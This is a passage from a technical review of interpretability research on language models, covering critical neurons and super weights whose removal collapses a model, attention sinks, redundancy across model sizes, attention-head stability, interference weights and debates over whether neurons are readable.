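Any one of the four neurons is enough to prevent collapse. If we measure damage as the increase in log perplexity, removing all four from the smaller model does about 126 times as much damage as the four separate removals combined. We would expect a joint-damage ratio this far above 1 if the neurons back each other up. The models have spares for whatever these neurons do, but only a few, so the collapse isn't caused by losing a single feature, and it isn't graceful degradation either.

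A sensitive enough measure can show some damage before the collapse. In the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 after one removal and 0.46 after two, and it was still the top answer both times. After the third removal, its probability fell to 0.000005 and it ranked 30,698th.

### Super weights

In earlier work, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight can have a similar effect. They called these super weights and located them by looking for sudden spikes in activations around the down-projection. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removals in five models. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

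| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy on a multiple-choice test even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The test only compares the probabilities of four fixed answers, and a model can still rank these correctly when it can no longer write sensible text. So how severe a collapse looks depends partly on whether the model has to generate an answer or only choose one.

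Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all modern models have super weights, because removing two weights from each of five other models had almost no effect. This evidence is weak because they chose the largest weights in those models without looking for activation spikes, and a large weight does little if the activation it multiplies is small. Qin and colleagues also found critical neurons in versions of three of the five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The replication does show that a weight's size is not enough to identify a super weight, much as size was a poor guide to importance in image classifiers.

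### How a few huge values can steer a model

Super weights matter because they help produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the main vector, often at the first token. According to Delisle and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that these values hardly depend on the input and attract attention to the tokens where they occur. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, which constrains attention in later layers.

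Normalization links the large values to attention. Suppose one of the 4,096 values in a token's main vector is 1,000 and the others have magnitude 1. Many transformers normalize a vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which here is about 15.7. The large value becomes 63.9 and the others shrink to 0.06, so the normalized vector is almost the same whatever the other values represent. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls these near-constant vectors implicit parameters because later layers can use them like fixed weights.

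Attention heads use massive activations to create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. Suppose the sink has a match score of 8 and 100 other tokens have scores of 0. Softmax gives the sink 97% of the attention and the other tokens a combined 3%. If the massive activation disappears and the sink's score drops to 0, the other tokens receive 99%. The head then adds about 30 times as much of their content to the main vector, and many other heads may do the same.

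*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested the link to attention by removing the neuron block's contribution to the first token in the layers where massive activations emerge. Attention sinks then did not form. Some models, including Pythia 410M, build up massive activations in more than one stage, which might help explain why several neurons sometimes have to be removed before a model collapses.

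### Shared machinery or content?

These results suggest a distinction between shared machinery that every computation in a model needs, such as the scaling of the main vector, and content specific to one behaviour, such as the name of a capital city. If ten attention heads each held a copy of the same fact, losing one head would do little harm. But if all ten relied on the same sink, losing the sink would disrupt every copy at once. A model can therefore store its content redundantly and still depend on a few neurons.

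Some of the evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. Three of the largest models scored zero on all seven of Qin and colleagues' benchmarks after the removals. But the search selected neurons whose removal ruins ordinary text prediction, and a model that can only write backslashes will fail any test that requires a written answer. A more informative result is that in one model the search found the same three neurons for 16 passages in five languages. The three neurons found in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B were also critical in the original version, before that tuning, where removing them raised perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351.

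Qin and colleagues got the best evidence by scaling the critical neurons' activations by different factors, instead of only setting them to zero.

| Multiplier | Perplexity, Llama 70B | Perplexity, distilled Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

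Reversing the sign of the activations did far less damage than setting them to zero, although it changes each activation by twice as much. If the sign carried content, such as whether a statement is true, reversing it should do at least as much harm as zeroing. The result is consistent with the neurons mainly supplying a large value. In the normalization example, changing 1,000 to −1,000 leaves the root mean square at 15.7, so the other values still shrink to 0.06. Halving it to 500 only moves the normalized large value from 63.9 to 63.5.

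However, the simple example doesn't explain everything. It implies that multiplying by 0.3 should be nearly harmless too, but doing so raised perplexity to 2,194 in one model and 11,940 in the other. Multiplying by 5 hurt one model badly and the other only slightly. The sets also include neurons in the last layers, and the example doesn't cover their role.

Qin and colleagues instead interpret the collapse as a loss of semantic information, and leave a possible connection with attention sinks to future work. They report that removing the critical neurons changed the normalization values by exactly zero on average. If they measured activations, that is hard to reconcile with a large change in the model's output. They may have compared the fixed multipliers that normalization layers learn in training. The model also collapsed when they removed normalization from one layer at a time, but all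 the other layers kept theirs.

A training experiment by Subramanian and colleagues provides indirect support. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B on science questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the down-projections, accuracy rose to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. The largest weights thus seem to be a poor place to store new information, as we would expect if the rest of the model depends on them staying the same.

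Researchers could test this directly by removing the critical neurons and then restoring only the massive activations at the sink tokens. If the model recovered, the missing part would be machinery. If the massive activations and sinks returned but particular facts or skills did not, the neurons would also hold content. They could also check whether content is still readable from the damaged model's main vector, although some disruption there would fit either explanation.

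Models trained without massive activations offer another way to test whether critical neurons matter because they produce those activations. If that explanation is right, these models should not have critical neurons of the same kind. If they collapse just as easily when a few neurons are removed, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while preserving attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) does the same by a different method, and argues that massive activations help to stabilize training by weakening the strong learning signals that sinks receive.

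### Models that also process images

A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model, so researchers can damage the two parts separately. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, did this in LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. Removing the same four neurons, all outputs of the language model's down-projections, raised perplexity from 2–3.3 to over 10,000 for photographs of all ten kinds of object tested. Two of the neurons were in layer 1 and two in layer 30, out of 32 layers numbered from 0.

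Removing 17–30% of the image network's neurons, by contrast, reduced the match between LLaVA's descriptions and the photographs to roughly chance level, but perplexity rose at most fourfold. This fits the distinction between machinery and content, because LLaVA lost information about the photographs but could still write fluently.

InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, has a language model of the same size and width as LLaVA's, but it lost between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection outputs before it collapsed. It may be more robust, but Lu and colleagues ranked its neurons differently. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient, which estimates how strongly a small change in the activation would affect the loss. In Qin and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models, removing 1,000 neurons chosen by a gradient-based ranking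 still missed the critical ones. InstructBLIP could therefore have a small critical set that Lu and colleagues' ranking missed.

### Readable in every expert, but fragile

A feature can also look redundant because researchers can read it from many parts of a model. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers replaces the usual neuron block with 64 smaller blocks, called experts. A router chooses eight experts for each token and averages their outputs.

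Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to distinguish sentences with moral content from similar neutral ones. In one pair, a woman reported either her company's illegal dumping or its quarterly earnings. Of the 1,024 probes, one for each expert in each layer, 1,020 were over 75% accurate. In layer 14, the probes for all 64 experts were at least 84% accurate, so counting the experts from which the distinction can be read would suggest that the model has 64 copies of it.

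The information in OLMoE was nevertheless easier to disrupt than in OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary model with the same number of layers and main-vector dimension. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to each layer's output and recorded the lowest noise level that reduced a probe's accuracy below 60%. The average was 0.92 in OLMoE and 3.81 in OLMo-2, although probes on both intact models peaked at 99% accuracy.

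Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to output dilution. On average, the outputs of the ordinary model's neuron blocks varied 74 times as much between texts as those of OLMoE's expert blocks. When there is no noise, the probe can read a weak signal by amplifying it with large weights, but those weights also amplify any noise that is added.

Averaging the experts can explain only part of this gap. If eight outputs of equal size point in unrelated directions, their average is smaller than each one by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and if they point in the same direction, it is no smaller. Most of the factor of 74 must therefore come from something else, such as smaller outputs from the individual experts. The two models also differed in training data and training time.

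The noise test also partly measures the scale of the activations, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. If we multiplied all of a layer's activations by ten, they would hold the same information but tolerate ten times as much noise. The test shows that OLMoE's signal is fragile to noise of a fixed size, but noise proportional to the activations might affect the two models equally.

The experts do provide some protection against separate faults. When Reblitz-Richardson added independent noise to each expert's output, the average level needed to make the probe fail was 1.8, compared with 0.6 for noise added after averaging. The ratio is close to the 2.8 expected from averaging eight independent errors. Averaging can't reduce noise added after the experts' outputs are combined, however many experts hold the information.

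The 64 readable signals are not independent copies, because all the experts in a layer receive the same input. If that input already contains information about whether a sentence is moral, even experts that do nothing special with morality may pass it on. The probes were already about 92% accurate after 0.4% of training and hardly improved afterwards. Damage to the shared input could affect all 64 experts at once.

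Reblitz-Richardson did not remove any experts or test the model's moral judgements, so the results don't show whether its behaviour is redundant. An earlier experiment in the same project illustrates that information a probe can read may have little effect on what a model does. Training pushed an ordinary model's activations about three standard deviations along a direction that a probe had found, but ratings of its behaviour barely changed.

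## What can small models tell us about large ones?

Researchers often look for a mechanism in a small model, where they can test every part and train many copies, and then expect something similar in a large one. Differences in redundancy can mislead them in two ways. They may wrongly conclude that a part of a narrow model performs a behaviour because removing it does a lot of damage, when the part only overlaps with features the behaviour depends on. In a redundant model, removing a part that does perform the behaviour may change nothing, so they may dismiss it as irrelevant.

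### Damage without a mechanism

Suppose removing one attention head from a narrow model lowers its accuracy on a task from 90% to 50%. As a control, the researcher should then remove other heads from the same layer, one at a time, choosing heads whose outputs are about as large. If removing these heads lowers accuracy to 55% on average, only 5 of the 40 lost points are specific to the first head.

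Controls can reverse a comparison between widths. In a wider model, removing the corresponding head might lower accuracy from 90% to 78%, while the controls lower it to 89%. The total drop is smaller than in the narrow model (12 points against 40), but the drop beyond that of the controls is larger (11 points against 5).

The first head may still be involved even if the controls also cause damage, since it could both perform the behaviour and overlap with other features. Trying several kinds of ablation helps to tell these two effects apart. As in the pentagon example, damage that occurs with projection but not with accurate subtraction is probably collateral. If replacing a part's output with zeros causes damage but replacing it with its average value doesn't, the damage may only reflect the loss of the part's usual output.

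### A mechanism without damage

Because backups can hide a mechanism when parts are removed one at a time, researchers also need to remove parts together, but they can't try every combination. The largest Pythia model in Venkatesh's study has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Researchers can run far fewer tests by removing one suspected head and then testing each of the other 1,023 in the damaged model, where a backup that did nothing before may now be essential. Random pairs can serve as controls.

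If removing a group of neurons does no harm, that result applies only to groups of the size tested. For example, the two small Llama models with four critical neurons still worked after losing any three of them.

A width sweep, in which researchers train the same design at several widths, can help tell these cases apart. They should keep the depth and data fixed and train each network for long enough. The table shows what the earlier theory predicts will happen when they project out a feature's direction.

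| Role of the removed feature | Damage from removing it alone, as width grows | Damage from removing it with its suspected backups |
|---|---|---|
| Performs the behaviour, with no backup | stays large | stays large |
| Performs the behaviour, with backups only in wide models | shrinks | stays large |
| Only overlaps with features the behaviour uses | shrinks | shrinks |

Without the joint removals, the last two rows look the same. A sweep also needs several training runs at each width, because two networks of the same width can differ as much as a narrow network differs from a wide one.

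### Retraining the same transformer

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a transformer's attention heads change when it is retrained from a different random start. The researchers trained 1,210 networks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations had two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without neuron blocks, and used one of two training methods. The researchers trained each of these 50 times. The other two configurations used GPT-2 small's design, with one training method each, and were trained five times each.

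For any text, a head's attention weights form a table of how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier one. Bali and colleagues compared a head's tables with those of every head in the same layer of another network, using cosine similarity averaged over 100 texts. They took the highest similarity from each of the other networks and averaged these to get the head's stability. A stability of 1 means that every retrained network had a head with the same attention pattern.

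In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was around the middle, 40% to 80% of the way through. Heads in the middle layers also resembled their neighbours least, so the heads with the fewest apparent duplicates were the hardest to find again in another network.

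A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of a head's function survives. Suppose one head attends equally to every position so far and another attends only to the current position. On a text of n tokens, the similarity of their tables is

√[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n]

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from 5 to 50 tokens. The measure itself may explain some of that fall, because it is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50 even though the heads do different things in both cases.

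They also set each head to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more, but the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, the most important heads in those layers are also the least likely to appear in another network.

The choice of optimizer also affected stability. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rest of each update, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed perplexity. The main vector was more stable than the heads with both optimizers, but Bali and colleagues measured its stability differently, so the values are not directly comparable. Networks may be able to build similar main vectors from different heads.

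A list of heads from one small model may describe only the solution that one training run reached, especially if the heads are in the middle layers. An ablation result that is correct for that network might not hold for another of the same size. A claim about what information the main vector holds at a given depth may transfer better.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of width. The 24 smaller configurations all had a 512-dimensional main vector, and GPT-2 small differs from them in depth and training text as well as width. Doubling the heads per layer slightly narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. But choosing the best match from 16 heads instead of 8 raises the score even if the heads are no more stable.

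### Connections that serve no purpose

Some researchers read a mechanism from the weights instead of removing parts, and in a crowded network many of those weights are misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrate this in the toy model of superposition. Combining the model's two steps gives

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

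The matrix WᵀW contains one weight for every pair of features. Ideally, the weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and all the others would be 0. In the pentagon, the weights between different features are 0.31 or −0.81, which are the overlaps between their directions. These interference weights do nothing useful but are unavoidable in so few dimensions.

One way to define interference is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, but nobody knows the ideal weights outside a toy model. Another way is to remove each weight and measure the loss. If the loss rises, the weight was useful, and if it falls or stays the same, the weight was interference. This works for any model in principle, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features.

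Retraining can help identify interference weights with less work. Olah and colleagues trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Using this test on language models would first require matching the features of the two networks. The results for attention heads also suggest that useful parts can differ between runs, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a weight is interference.

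Interference weights can't be identified by size alone either. In a second toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated calculation, they overlapped in size with useful weights. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary.

### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). Its main vector has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. To make the neuron block easier to read, they replaced it with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the block's output from its input. They then calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. There are about 331 million of these virtual weights, while the original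 model has 2.9 million parameters.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of the word ending "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Given all of "ACETYLCHOLINE" except the final letter, the model still predicts "E" because other contributions outweigh the effect of this weight.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove a weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse:

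effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here *a* is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance is computed using the model's probabilities *p* for those tokens. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token. If the token's probability is 0.5, the formula gives 0.125. If the probability is 0.0001, it gives about 0.00005, which is 2,500 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the score of a token that the rest of the model makes very improbable. The weight from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from "IN".

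Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing interference did not make the model simple, however. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that a different set of features would give a shorter description. Removing a virtual weight also has no equivalent in the original network, because each one is a product of several matrices whose entries contribute to many others.

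A narrow model may be harder to interpret because its directions overlap more by chance. If 4,096 output directions of length one pointed at random in 256 dimensions, the largest overlap with any given feature would typically be about 0.23, so a useful connection of strength 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance overlaps. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest chance overlap would be about 0.06, so the same connection would stand out. However, trained directions are not random, and a wider model may add more features. Neither of the two Anthropic studies varied the width to test this.

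### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a model with few connections, so that its mechanisms are easier to follow. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, then searched for the smallest part of the model that could perform each task. According to Turner and colleagues, Gao's team found that models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but less capable, and that making the models larger improved this trade-off.

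A larger network could be easier to read than a small one if both have the same number of nonzero weights. If a layer has 1,000 nonzero incoming weights and 50 neurons, each neuron has 20 inputs on average. With 500 neurons, each has two. The wider layer can use different neurons for separate calculations, so a researcher has fewer connections to trace for each neuron. A small network trained the ordinary way may be hard to read because its calculations have to share neurons.

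These results don't show how many spares an ordinary network has, because the constraint changes what training produces. The small circuits may also misrepresent the sparse networks themselves. In a replication that Turner and colleagues describe, Drori found that these circuits could be small and interpretable without reflecting how the model computes its answer. One check is to remove the circuit from the full model, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for copying.

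### Are the neurons of large models already readable?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including evidence in a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote. One example in that paper was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

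Cammarata's explanation is that neurons develop additional, related functions during training. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with smaller related ones, while about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained.

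A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If 90% of poles have one main job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two such poles, depending on how often the other 10% of poles belong to the same neuron. Even a neuron with two such poles could have one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, have one main meaning. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. Random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 4 percentage points, so most of the change must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

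Critics dispute the essay's standard for calling a neuron single-meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, says in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that the standard is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

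The number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on how finely researchers divide them. Cammarata would group a neuron's two or three meanings together. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining neurons that respond to several things, instead separates meanings such as causation and the use of prepositions and explains each one separately. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split some mixed neurons, in the same network as the cat-and-car neuron, into cleaner features. A broad label such as "V shape" can be correct even if a finer division is also useful.

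Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that neurons are a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that ordinary neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. But readable neurons would not remove interference weights. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a main vector of 1,600 dimensions, so their outgoing directions would have to overlap even if each neuron had a single job.

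Cammarata also claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which would make a large model easier to interpret than a small one. The estimates for GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B fit that claim but are weak evidence for it, because the two models differ in depth, design and training data, and one estimate counts neurons while the other counts poles. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and has promised a technical companion paper.

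The percentages describe what activates a readable neuron, not what would happen if someone removed it. If ten neurons each detect French text, all ten may be easy to interpret even though the model can lose any one of them. A neuron that the model does need may be hard to interpret from its activation. A forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, reports small sets of neurons in Gemma-2-2B with large effects on the output that random controls did not reproduce. Its author is reasonably confident that such sets exist, but less confident that people can interpret them or that they are common across tasks and models.
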